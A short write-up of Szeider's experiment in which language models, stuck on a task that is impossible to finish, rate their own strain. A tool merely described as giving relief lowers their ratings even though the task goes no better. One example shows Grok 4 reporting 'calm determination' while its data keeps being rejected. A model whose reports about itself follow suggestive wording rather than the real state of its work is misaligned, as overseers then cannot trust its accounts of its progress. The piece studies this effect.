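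Szeider's experiment tested language models' reports about their state over many steps, not their reasons for acting. The models had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission with a new demand. With each action, they described their state and rated their strain from 1 to 7. Some had a second tool described as clearing "accumulated state" and relieving strain, while others had a neutral tool for checking the system's status. Neither tool made the task possible.

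After using the relief tool, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average. After the neutral tool, the change was 0.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 and −0.08 for GPT-5.1. The relief tool's description produced the effect even when the tool returned a neutral message. Telling the models to ignore such language and judge only by their progress did not reliably prevent it.

Part of the drop may reflect when the models used the relief tool. Its description recommended it for moments of high strain, when ratings might have fallen anyway, and the neutral tool's description did not. But ratings were also lower over the whole session in runs with the relief tool, which timing alone would not explain.

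Szeider leaves open whether the reports are inaccurate or whether the wording changes some internal state that they describe. Either way, they are a poor guide to how the task is going. In one example, Grok 4 called its state "persistent" and rated its strain at 5 before using the relief tool. Afterwards it reported "calm determination" and a strain of 3, while the system kept rejecting its data.
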